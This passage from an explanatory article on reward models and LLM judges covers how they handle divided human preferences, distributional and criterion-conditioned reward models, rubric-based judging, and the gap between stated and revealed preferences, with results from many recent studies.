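The researchers' own results cast doubt on their claim that the reasoning deserves the credit. Two other reward models of the same reasoning type averaged about 58%, and judges with extended reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than those without it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that reasoning improved scores on fixed test pairs but usually led to worse results once the reward model was used to train a language model. The 52.7% average is also unreliable, because one of the four conventional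 models was built for mathematics, and its English scores match those of another model in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake. Without those two models, the rest would still score between 52% and 63%.

The gap between general reward models and people can be even wider when a writing task has explicit requirements. On one measure of judging whether a text meets detailed requirements, *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) reports scores of 79.4 for human annotators, but 32.9 and 45.3 for two recent Skywork models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained for the task scored 78.0. Explicit requirements leave less to taste, so these scores are stronger evidence of how poorly a general model can handle an unfamiliar task than of disagreement between people.

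The pattern also appears in graphic design. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare AI-generated designs. None of nine existing scoring models and judges agreed with the majority of five designers more than 55% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, compared with 74.1% for a single human rater.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to isolate personal taste. For each of 2,830 questions, they had a language model write one answer that met the asker's personal requirements and another that avoided them. They then tested whether reward models and judges could pick the first answer without any information about the asker. If the two answers differed only in how well they suited one person, the models would have no way to beat 50%, but the best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, got between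 72% and 76%, depending on the subject.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal requirements and qualities that everyone likes, and their human ratings support that explanation. Annotators gave the chosen answers average helpfulness ratings of 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. The models could therefore score well by picking the generally better answer, so their results are little evidence of how well they account for a particular person's preferences. Larger models were not consistently better. The 20-billion-parameter version of the InternLM2 reward model did worse in all three subjects than the 7-billion-parameter version.

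Flaws in training can also lower accuracy even when people agree. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model 25 times on different parts of PRISM and of Community Alignment. They included each pair in the training data for 20 runs and held it out for the other five, so they could compare the model's predictions for the same pair with and without training on it.

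In PRISM, the model became very confident about pairs where the participant had rated one answer far above the other, but only if it had trained on them. When the researchers held out the same pairs, the size of the participant's preference made almost no difference to the model's confidence except at the extremes. The model seems to have memorised the easy pairs without learning what made them easy. It also learned which language models people usually liked, apparently from their writing style, and did badly on unseen pairs where the participant had rejected an answer from one of those models. On unseen pairs, it relied too heavily on simple cues such as length and whether the answer complied with the request. A larger model from the same family gave similar results.

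Gârbacea argues that averaging contradictory votes creates misleading patterns, which a language model can exploit during training. The experiments by Verhoeven and colleagues don't distinguish this effect from ordinary overfitting. They do show that human disagreement is only one of the limits on reward models' accuracy, and that better training could raise accuracy on subjective requests without any information about the user.

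### Score gaps on divided pairs

Even a reward model with the highest achievable accuracy would mispredict the preferences of everyone who holds the minority view. It could at least reflect this disagreement by giving two answers nearly equal scores when people are evenly divided between them.

Padmakumar and colleagues asked the three annotators who sorted their 150 pairs to guess how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and compared the average guess with a reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The accuracy ceiling cannot explain the lower correlation, because the target is the division of opinion itself, which a perfect model could match however divided people were. The test was small, however, and part of the difference came from two datasets that the model had not trained on. Without them,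 the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and compared their predictions with real annotators' votes on 500 held-out pairs from each. One model, which predicted HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, scored the two answers in a pair almost as far apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers as when they agreed. The average gap was 1.34 points on those strongly divided pairs and 1.57 on pairs where no annotator had opposed the majority's choice. It was 1.22 across all diverging pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

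The researchers then used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to check whether a small gap could serve as a warning of disagreement. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen strongly divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair that isn't strongly divided, so 0.5 means the gap is useless as a warning. On MultiPref, the results ranged from 0.40 for Nemotron, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, to 0.49 for one of Skywork's. On HelpSteer2, they were all between 0.48 and 0.49.

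A value below 0.5 means that divided pairs tend to have larger gaps than other pairs, but most of these results are too close to 0.5 to show this. If 11% of the test pairs were strongly divided, as in MultiPref overall, there would be only about 55 of them, and chance alone could shift the result by 0.08. Nemotron's 0.40 is harder to attribute to chance. One possible reason for it is that people seldom feel strongly about two nearly identical answers. The answers in a strongly divided pair are therefore likely to be clearly different, and a reward model may give them a large gap.

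Training a Bradley–Terry model on every annotator's vote instead of the majority choice made it less confident in general, but no better at identifying which pairs divided people. In theory, opposing votes should narrow the gap between two answers' scores when annotators disagree, but the gap also narrowed on pairs where they agreed. On those agreed pairs in MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% after training on all the votes.

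### Verdicts from LLM judges

An LLM judge can declare a tie, which would often be a sensible verdict when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the standard instructions from Arena-Hard, a benchmark developed by the LMArena group, and counted how often it named a winner:

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
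| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge declared ties more often when people did, so it could recognise two equally good answers. But when people strongly disagreed about a pair, it picked a winner at least as often as when they agreed. HelpSteer2 is a partial exception, though the judge still picked a winner in 57.3% of its strongly divided pairs.

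When one answer in a diverging pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it usually preferred one that suggested a solution or professional help, and tended to reject one that plainly stated that the model couldn't comply. For ambiguous requests, an LLM judge gave answers that covered several interpretations an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user what they meant. A developer might reasonably choose either way of handling ambiguity, but a model that asks questions would score lower on any benchmark that relies on such a judge.

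WildBench is a benchmark of this kind, with prompts from real conversations. To see how much disputed material it contained, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts how likely annotators are to give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. They multiplied the chance of a 1 by the chance of a 5. The product is close to zero if nearly everyone would give the answer a 3, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half would give it a 1 and half a 5. For each prompt, they averaged the product over answers from the five top-ranked language models. They then read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, about 5% of the benchmark.

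On 21 of the 50 prompts, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the compliant answer every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. On six of those, one of the models asked for clarification, and that model lost five times. The audit shows that a model could lose marks on WildBench for a cautious policy that some users would prefer. It doesn't show that WildBench's overall rankings are wrong, because the numbers are small and the researchers went looking for the worst cases.

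Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. The results would be easier to interpret, since the remaining wins would reflect something most people agree on. But the benchmark would no longer measure how models handle disputed requests, which may be where users most need to compare them.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

One inexpensive remedy keeps the single score and changes the training. Padmakumar and colleagues asked a language model to judge each training pair ten times, and used the results to set a margin m between 0 and 1. Ten identical verdicts give a margin of 1, an eight-to-two split gives 0.6, and an even split gives 0. The loss becomes

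loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

which pushes the scores further apart when the verdicts agree. The correlation with estimated opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and hardly changed for the others. The method assumes that a language model's hesitation reflects disagreement among people, which may not be true.

A *distributional reward model* goes further and predicts how opinions of an answer vary. In the main version by Zhang and colleagues, the network produces two numbers for each answer: the mean μ of people's opinions and their standard deviation σ. The difference between the opinions of answers A and B then follows a bell curve with

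mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

Someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other, and the correlation ρ accounts for this. The researchers estimate ρ during training from the share of annotators who called a tie.

They divide the bell curve into regions that match the labels annotators could choose. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a significant preference for A. The same limits with negative signs apply to B. The table shows what the model would predict if μ_A were half a point above μ_B, ρ were zero, and both answers had a standard deviation of either 0.3 or 1.

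| Annotator's label | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 1% | 24% |
| A slightly better | 49% | 26% |
| Tie | 49% | 26% |
| B slightly better | 1% | 16% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 8% |

An ordinary reward model would give the same half-point gap in both cases. The distributional model can represent the first as a mild consensus and the second as a real division. Training adjusts μ and σ to bring the predicted percentages close to the annotators' labels, so it uses every vote rather than just the majority choice.

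Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier trained a model of this type using only which answer won. That information can't fix the model's scale, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted chances of winning unchanged. Distinguishing slight from significant preferences, with fixed limits at 0.5 and 1.5, fixes the scale. When Zhang and colleagues trained the earlier version on MultiPref, it picked the annotators' preferred answer only 53.3% of the time, and its AUROC for detecting divided pairs was 0.549. Their own version reached 66.4% and 0.615. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model had almost the same accuracy, 66.3%, but an AUROC of 0.458.

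On HelpSteer2, the model that predicts the probability of each rating was best at detecting disagreement among readers, with an AUROC of 0.648, but it was about two points less accurate than the version that predicts a bell curve. It may detect disagreement better because separate probabilities can show that half of readers would give an answer a 1 and the other half a 5, which a bell curve can't do with its single peak.

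An AUROC of 0.615 or 0.648 is still modest, since the model would rank a divided pair as less divisive than an ordinary one more than a third of the time. That may be good enough to find prompts for people to check, as in the WildBench audit, but not to decide automatically which pairs to exclude from training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) later tested the approach on more data. It trains bell-curve models on four datasets with several judgments per comparison, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and uses the split among annotators as the training target.

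A large predicted spread can come from careless votes as well as differences in taste, so a developer who sees a high σ can't tell whether to collect more careful labels or to write two kinds of answer. Even a perfect forecast of the spread would describe only the population. A chatbot could use it to decide when to offer two versions of a divisive answer, or to ask which one the user would like, but not to work out which one Ana prefers.

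## Reward models that judge by a stated criterion

If Ana says she prefers concise answers, a reward model can use her statement as an input. A *criterion-conditioned reward model* takes the prompt, the answer, and a criterion, which is a statement in words of what should count as better. Its score is r(criterion, prompt, answer) instead of r(prompt, answer), with the criterion taking the place of z in the earlier formula. An LLM judge can do the same job if its instruction includes the criterion.

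Ana could also put her criterion in the prompt, which general reward models already read. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested how well this works. Language models wrote four answers in contrasting styles to each of 1,097 requests, then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery went with a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one went with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models scored the intended answer above an alternative 70.0% of the time, and above all three alternatives 49.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 25%, so these models respond to a preference in the prompt, but not reliably.

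An earlier approach was to train a separate reward model for each purpose. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who asks for a list of valuable films, and who may want to read about acting and cinematography at a film seminar but about commercial value at a business meeting. They had ChatGPT answer the same questions as a specialist in each of four fields, then fine-tuned a general reward model separately on each field's preferences. This approach requires new data and more training for every new purpose, whereas a model that takes a criterion as input needs only a sentence stating the new criterion.

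### Two ways to be wrong

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues developed an early model of the second kind in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). They call the extra input a context, which can be a criterion, a description of the situation or a profile of the user. GPT-4 Turbo wrote their training data, pairing two answers to the same prompt with two criteria that favoured opposite answers. One prompt asked for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion called for nutritional and historical facts, and the second for the economic impact on the food industry.

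A model that ignores the criterion can get only about half of these examples right. Given the criterion, the researchers' seven-billion-parameter reward model, fine-tuned on similar examples, got 98.5% right, and GPT-4 Turbo got 90.1%. People who judged 100 of the examples agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time.

Pitis and colleagues also separate two sources of error. Write g(c) for the true gap between two answers' scores under the user's criterion c, and ĝ(c) for the model's estimate. If the system wrongly assumes that the user's criterion is c′, then

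|g(c) − ĝ(c′)| ≤ |g(c) − ĝ(c)| + |ĝ(c) − ĝ(c′)|.

The first term on the right is the error from judging badly by the correct criterion, and the second is the error from using the wrong one. Suppose the short answer is better for Ana by 2 points. The model estimates 1.5 points when it uses her criterion, but −1 when it scores for detail instead. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from poor judgement and 2.5 from the wrong criterion. A better criterion-conditioned model can reduce only the first part.

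### One pair, two training examples

The *Customizable Reward Model* (CRM) of Jia and colleagues uses the criteria that GPT-4o wrote for LMArena comparisons. To see how it turns one comparison into training data, suppose a visitor asked the earlier question about gold and silver necklaces and voted for the 53-word answer, B, over the 356-word answer, A.

GPT-4o's list of criteria for A might include "prefer answers that explore several considerations", and its list for B "prefer concise answers". It writes both without seeing the vote, and each list contains about four or five criteria on average. The comparison then becomes two training examples:

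| Criteria | Prompt and answers | Label | Relation to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to favour A | The same | A is better | Reversed |
| Written to favour B | The same | B is better | Matched |

The label depends only on which answer GPT-4o was arguing for. If the visitor had voted for A, only the last column would change. The votes therefore don't affect which answer the CRM learns to prefer. In testing, the votes separate the examples whose criteria favor the visitor's choice from those whose criteria favor the other answer.

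Because the two examples have opposite labels, the model also can't succeed through a general preference for one kind of answer. If it ignores the criteria and gives B an 80% chance of being better in both examples, its loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22, on one and −log 0.2, or 1.61, on the other, for an average of 0.92. The lowest average loss it can get without using the criteria is 0.69, by predicting 50% each time. If it uses the criteria and gives the answer labeled better a 95% chance in each example, the average loss falls to 0.05.

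### Two training losses

Jia and colleagues built CRMs from four Qwen3 language models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each for at most three passes through the data, on a single graphics processor, and tried two losses. The first is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with the criteria c added:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(c, prompt, chosen) − r(c, prompt, rejected)).

This version is *pointwise*. The network reads one answer at a time and gives it a score, without access to the other answer. The second version is *pairwise*, and reads both answers together. It produces a single number, which the sigmoid turns into the probability p that B is better:

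p = sigmoid(r(c, prompt, A, B)),

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

Here y is 1 if the criteria favour B and 0 if they favour A, so only one of the two terms counts in each example. The final CRM uses this second loss. The model compares two answers and doesn't score either one separately.

### Adding noise to the criteria

GPT-4o's criteria always fit the two answers, because it had read both. A real user's criteria might be brief or irrelevant, or each answer might satisfy some of them. Jia and colleagues imitate these problems in three ways, and leave the label unchanged each time:

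- **Removal** deletes some of the criteria. On the unfamiliar topics, this cuts the average list from 4.5 criteria to 1.9.
- **Addition** inserts criteria that are unrelated to those for the other answer, and lengthens the average list to 6.4.
- **Replacement** swaps some of the criteria for ones that favour the other answer.

In the necklace example, replacement might turn one of B's criteria into "prefer answers that explore several considerations". The label would still be B, because most of the list supports B and the researchers treat every criterion as equally important. That is a strong assumption, because someone who cared most about exploring several considerations might reasonably choose A. The researchers add this noise to the training data to make the CRM more robust, and to separate test sets to measure whether that worked.

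### Accuracy with and without noise

The table shows accuracy on 980 pairs from unfamiliar topics. The last three columns use the reversed labels, which were harder for the LLM judges.

| Model | Matched | Reversed | Removal | Addition | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 83.5% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | 74.8% | 75.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 85.2% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 74.3% |
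| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 78.6% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 67.9% |
| CRM-8B | 97.9% | 97.2% | 93.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| CRM-4B | 97.0% | 97.5% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 93.5% |
| CRM-1.7B | 92.9% | 92.9% | 87.7% | 89.9% | 87.7% |
| CRM-0.6B | 68.4% | 63.8% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 57.7% |

Results were similar on 793 pairs with unfamiliar kinds of criteria. Without noise, CRM-4B averaged 97.3% and GPT-4.1 averaged 92.0% across the matched and reversed labels of both test sets. The small difference between CRM-4B and CRM-8B could easily be due to chance. But the 0.6-billion-parameter model was barely better than guessing on unfamiliar criteria, so this method seems to need a language model of at least moderate ability.

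CRM-4B has its largest lead over GPT-4.1 when some criteria have been replaced, scoring 93.5% against 72.1%. The labels are also most questionable in this case, because a judge that gives more weight to a replaced criterion than to the rest of the list is marked wrong. The CRM's training included the rule that the majority of the list decides. But training with noise explains only a little of the lead, since a version that Jia and colleagues trained without noise still scored 89.5%.

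They also removed or changed other parts of CRM-4B:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Matched | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no criteria | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Trained, no criteria | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| Untrained, with criteria | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| Trained with the pointwise ranking loss | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Trained with the pairwise loss, without noise | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Full CRM-4B | 97.0% | 97.5% |

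Without criteria, the model picks the same answer when the label is reversed, so the two figures in each row must add up to 100%. A model that predicts the votes better is therefore worse for someone who wants the opposite. With criteria, both figures can be high.

### Judges and unpopular criteria

GPT-4.1's score falls from 95.7% to 89.3% when the criteria oppose the original vote, even though the prompt and answers are the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score falls by almost 12 points. Jia and colleagues infer that LLM judges learned the general public's preferences during training, and that these preferences interfere with how the judges apply the stated criteria.

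As a rough illustration, suppose the criteria add 2.6 to the log-odds of choosing the intended answer, and general taste adds 0.5 when it agrees with them and subtracts 0.5 when it doesn't. The judge would then be right 96% of the time on matched labels (sigmoid(3.1)) and 89% of the time on reversed ones (sigmoid(2.1)), close to GPT-4.1's results. It would mostly follow the criteria, but people with unpopular criteria would get wrong verdicts more than twice as often as people whose criteria match general taste.

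Another possible cause is that GPT-4o wrote vaguer criteria for the less popular answer, perhaps because it found fewer strengths to describe. The CRM scored 97.5% on reversed labels, so those criteria contained enough information to identify the intended answer. However, the CRM had trained on thousands of other criteria written by GPT-4o, so it could have learned to interpret hints that GPT-4.1 missed.

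Other studies have found that judges sometimes disregard instructions. Pitis and colleagues told models to give poor answers higher ratings, explaining that they were looking for bad examples. On LMArena comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo still preferred the voter's choice 39% of the time, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 70% of the time, and the researchers' own fine-tuned model 52% of the time. Training on sensible criteria had therefore not taught the fine-tuned model to follow a perverse one. A bias toward longer answers could also make a judge less reliable on ordinary requests, such as a request for concise answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, ten of twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did on the same comparisons.

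### Why it helps to see both answers

With the pointwise ranking loss, CRM-4B was about 20 points less accurate than with the pairwise loss. On unfamiliar topics, it was even less accurate than the untrained Qwen3-4B given the same criteria. Jia and colleagues explain that many subjective criteria are comparative. A 53-word answer is concise next to a 356-word one, but not next to a single sentence. A network given both answers can compare them passage by passage and only has to pick the one that fits the criterion better. A network given a single answer has to score it on an absolute scale, precisely enough to rank it correctly against any other answer.

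A pointwise model could have an accurate scale for conciseness by lowering the score with every extra word. The difficulty is learning such a scale for each of tens of thousands of criteria, such as "in-depth" or "inspiring", from examples that show only which of two answers fits the criterion better.

Pairwise judgement also has drawbacks. To rank 16 answers, a pointwise model needs 16 scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 verdicts, which may form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). The verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges on average kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the answers were swapped. Jia and colleagues tested each pair in only one order, but the intended answer came first about half the time, so a CRM that strongly favoured one position could not have reached 97%.

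A judge can also contradict itself by giving answer A a higher score than answer B when it rates them separately, then choosing B when it compares them directly. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to avoid this. The judge's input includes a *rubric*, a written set of criteria or scoring rules. In training, the judge first imitates judgments that follow a rubric, then learns to prefer verdicts that ignore irrelevant features such as the order or length of the answers, and finally gets a reward when its separate scores agree with its direct comparisons. The eight-billion-parameter version agreed with human annotators on 76.8% of the PandaLM test set, compared with 69.6% for the model it started from. Skipping the last stage lowered the result to 74.5%. The test measures agreement with one set of annotators, so it doesn't show whether the judge would change its verdict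 for a user with a different rubric.

### What the 97% measures

The CRM's test labels are produced the same way as its training labels. GPT-4o saw both answers and wrote criteria to favour one of them, and the CRM is correct if it picks that answer. Its 97% accuracy means that it can usually identify which answer the criteria were written to favour.

Nobody in the test started with the criteria and then chose an answer. The visitor who voted for the short necklace answer may have liked its modesty, or may have been in a hurry. Someone who asks for concise answers might still choose the long one because the short one offers no help, and the test can't detect this. The CRM might agree with such users 97% of the time, but the experiment doesn't estimate how often it would.

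Pitis and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the writer of a criterion knows which answer should win. They took 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which the voter had picked a winner and had GPT-4 write a context for each, once from only the prompt and the two answers, and once with the vote as well. The table shows how often three models then picked the voter's choice.

| Model | No context | Written without the vote | Written with the vote |
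|---|---|---|---|
| Their fine-tuned reward model | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 77.8% | 78.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% |

For their own model, a context written without the vote added less than one percentage point, while one written with the vote added almost 14. Most of the larger gain therefore came from information about the answer to be predicted. GPT-4o wrote the CRM's criteria without seeing the votes, but it was told which answer each list had to favour, and that answer became the label. This makes the CRM's test much closer to the last column than to the middle one.

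Part of the CRM's lead over GPT-4.1 may also come from familiarity with GPT-4o's writing. Jia and colleagues kept whole topics and kinds of criteria out of the training data for use in testing, but GPT-4o wrote the criteria for both. Results from Pitis and colleagues show how much such familiarity might matter. Their model scored 98.5% on criteria produced in the same way as its training data, but 78.7% on another team's dataset, which used system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot) as contexts. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 64.0% on that second dataset, so the dataset was probably harder or less clearly labelled, and some of what Pitis and colleagues' model learned in training evidently carried over.

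The test also leaves out cases where the criteria don't settle the choice. If Ana asks for humour and both answers are serious, the best prediction may be close to a 50% chance for each answer. Every CRM label marks one answer as the winner, even after criteria are removed or replaced.

The result is still useful because it tests a necessary skill. A model that could not connect "prefer concise answers" with the shorter of two texts would be useless to Ana. A test of the next step would need people to state their criteria before they see the answers and choose between them.

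### Labels from a panel of judges

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 criteria, or *principles*, about content, structure, tone, logic and style before any answers were generated. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a test called RABench. Ten language models answered each prompt, trying to follow a principle. Four LLM judges then scored and ranked the answers by how well they followed the principle, and an algorithm searched for the longest ranking that enough of the judges supported.

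RewardAnything is an eight-billion-parameter model that reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers. It writes out its reasoning, scores every answer and ranks them. The researchers trained it with a reinforcement learning method that generates several evaluations of the same list and reinforces the better ones. Most of the reward depended on agreement with the panel. The model lost more reward for reversing two answers that the panel had scored 5 and 2 than for reversing two scored 2 and 1.

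On RABench, RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. Its accuracy fell to 67.4% without the principles, 73.9% without the written reasoning, and 73.2% when it was trained on pairs instead of whole lists. The last result suggests that seeing several answers at once helps the model rank them.

These labels avoid the CRM's main problem, since nobody wrote a principle to favour a particular answer. They introduce a smaller one, because GPT-4.1 was on the panel whose consensus it had to match, which gave it an advantage. Two people checked every ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both considered valid. The two agreed on 89% of rankings, with a kappa of 0.57, but it is easier to accept a given ranking than to produce the same one independently.

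### Labels from people

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used comments from more than 7,000 annotators, who had explained in a few sentences what was good or bad about individual answers. A language model turned the comments into principles with yes-or-no verdicts, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. Three people checked a sample of 126 principles and their verdicts, and the majority accepted both in 88.9% of cases.

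The resulting model, Flexible Principles, reads a prompt, one answer and one principle, and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. Its score is

log P(yes) − log P(no).

If the reward model gives "yes" a 90% chance and "no" a 10% chance, the score is log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2. The model produces only one word, so it takes less than a tenth of a second, while models that write out their reasoning take more than ten seconds.

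The researchers tested it on PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, three human annotators all agreed that one answer satisfied a principle and the other didn't.

| Model | Accuracy on PrincipleBench |
|---|---|
| Flexible Principles | 91.6% |
| Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers | 89.5% |
| Flexible Principles with written reasoning | 83.8% |
| RewardAnything | 73.5% |

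This is stronger evidence about human judgement than the CRM's test, but weaker evidence that the model follows a criterion. The Bradley–Terry model was given no principle, yet scored only about two points lower, a difference of roughly ten pairs. The principles were qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy, clarity and freedom from repetition, so a model could do well by choosing the generally better answer. RewardAnything also had a harder test, because it compared answers directly and had to choose correctly in both orders. On another benchmark, it picked the correct answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

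The training data has a similar limitation. To reduce errors, Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept a principle only if every annotator of the answer had raised a similar one. This cut the number of principles from about 1.2 million to 100,000, and must have removed many of the personal preferences that a criterion-conditioned model would need to serve.

The success of Flexible Principles is consistent with the advantage of seeing both answers in the CRM experiments, because a model can tell whether an answer repeats itself by reading it alone but needs to see both answers to judge which is more inspiring. The effect of written reasoning is less clear, since it helped RewardAnything on its own benchmark but made Flexible Principles less accurate on PrincipleBench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness and too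 little to other qualities.

A better test of conflicting criteria would have people compare the same two answers on each criterion separately. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected such labels in *Multi-Crit* for judges that handle images as well as text. One answer may have better logic while the other invents fewer details, so a judge has to give opposite verdicts on the two criteria to match the human labels. A similar test on everyday writing requests would show how accurate the CRM remains when people supply the labels.

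### Newer models that use rubrics

Many newer reward models take a rubric with several criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of the score as

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where s₁ is how well the answer meets the first criterion and w₁ is the weight of that criterion. The weights are priorities, as in the formula that Cao and colleagues fitted to LLM judges, but here a user could set them directly. The CRM reads the whole list as text and has no separate place for weights.

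*RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) presents a fast model for judging answers against rubrics that describe several levels of quality. Without generating text, the model converts the answer and each description into lists of numbers, then turns their similarities into a probability for every level. On rubrics held out from training, it chose the exact level 75.4% of the time, compared with 49.8% for an LLM judge based on Qwen3-8B and 57.1% for Jev, a competing judge. But Jev ranked answers best on average on eight sets of human labels, so RubriX's lead on held-out rubrics doesn't establish that it is closer to human judgement.

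In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), the judge model reasons in a compressed sequence of internal states instead of words. The researchers changed one criterion in the rubric for 398 pairs of answers to favour a particular answer in each. On average, the log-odds of the judge choosing that answer rose by 4.58, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 99%. When they restored the original rubric but kept the internal states produced under the changed one, the judge's preference still shifted, so the criterion had affected the reasoning itself. This is good evidence that editing one sentence can control a verdict, but it doesn't establish that people applying the new criterion would choose the same answer.

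Models can also write their own rubrics so that users don't have to, but the results have been disappointing. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges were less accurate with criteria they had generated than with criteria from human annotators, and that giving them more computation didn't close the gap. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested a system in which one model writes a rubric and another applies it, and found that the second model did better without the rubric. The paper also criticises rubrics for usually applying each criterion separately and unconditionally. For example, a weighted sum can reward humour, but it can't make an exception for when someone is upset unless one of the criteria states that exception. A self-written rubric also contains no information about Ana beyond what is in her prompt.

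Users who can't describe what they want could give examples instead. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) takes a set of earlier comparisons and applies the same preference to a new pair of answers, without further training. On chat questions, its accuracy rose by 21.9 points as the number of examples increased from 1 to 64. It also followed examples that reversed the usual standard, with up to 89% accuracy, even when they favoured harmful or dishonest answers. Such a model could serve people with unpopular tastes, but developers would need another way to enforce limits that should apply to everyone.

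## Whether stated criteria match what people choose

When Ana says she prefers concise answers, she gives a *stated preference*. Her choices between actual answers show her *revealed preferences*. Economists and market researchers have long known that the two can differ. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect people's ideals or what seems socially acceptable, whereas real choices involve trade-offs.

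A criterion-conditioned reward model (CRM) takes a stated preference as input, and its users hope it will pick the answer they would have chosen themselves. This assumes that they know their criteria, can put them into words, and would choose accordingly. The CRM's 97% accuracy doesn't support these assumptions, because GPT-4o wrote the criteria to fit answers it had already read.

### How well people know their reasons

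The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises the argument as saying that people explain their choices with plausible theories about what matters, so their explanations are right if the theory is, but wrong when the real influence isn't obvious.

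Annotators' explanations of their choices between AI answers contain some information. Movva and colleagues found that 60.4% of the explanations in Community Alignment matched an active feature of the answer pair, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features. Corrected for chance as in kappa, the match rate is about 41% of the way from random to perfect.

The mismatches could come from noise or from people misjudging their own reasons. Many explanations were short, a language model did the matching, and 32 features can't cover every reason a person might have. An explanation would count as a mismatch if someone correctly said they liked an answer because it mentioned their home town, but also if they credited its accuracy when its length had swayed them.

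A match between an annotator's stated criterion and their choice shows that they named a real difference between the answers, but not that this difference caused the choice. An annotator could correctly notice that an answer was more practical and still have picked it for its bullet points.

Voters may have no reason for some of their choices. *Who Defines "Best"?* found more than 1,000 LMArena prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, although the two replies were often almost the same.

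### Putting a taste into words

People may recognise what they like without being able to describe it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of a community's taste fits into words. Their data cover 2.8 million texts and the judgements that people had made of them, such as upvotes on stories and acceptances of academic papers. One predictor used only scores on written criteria and automatic checks. The other could also learn from the text itself. The share of the taste that words and checks capture is then

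(AUC of the criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

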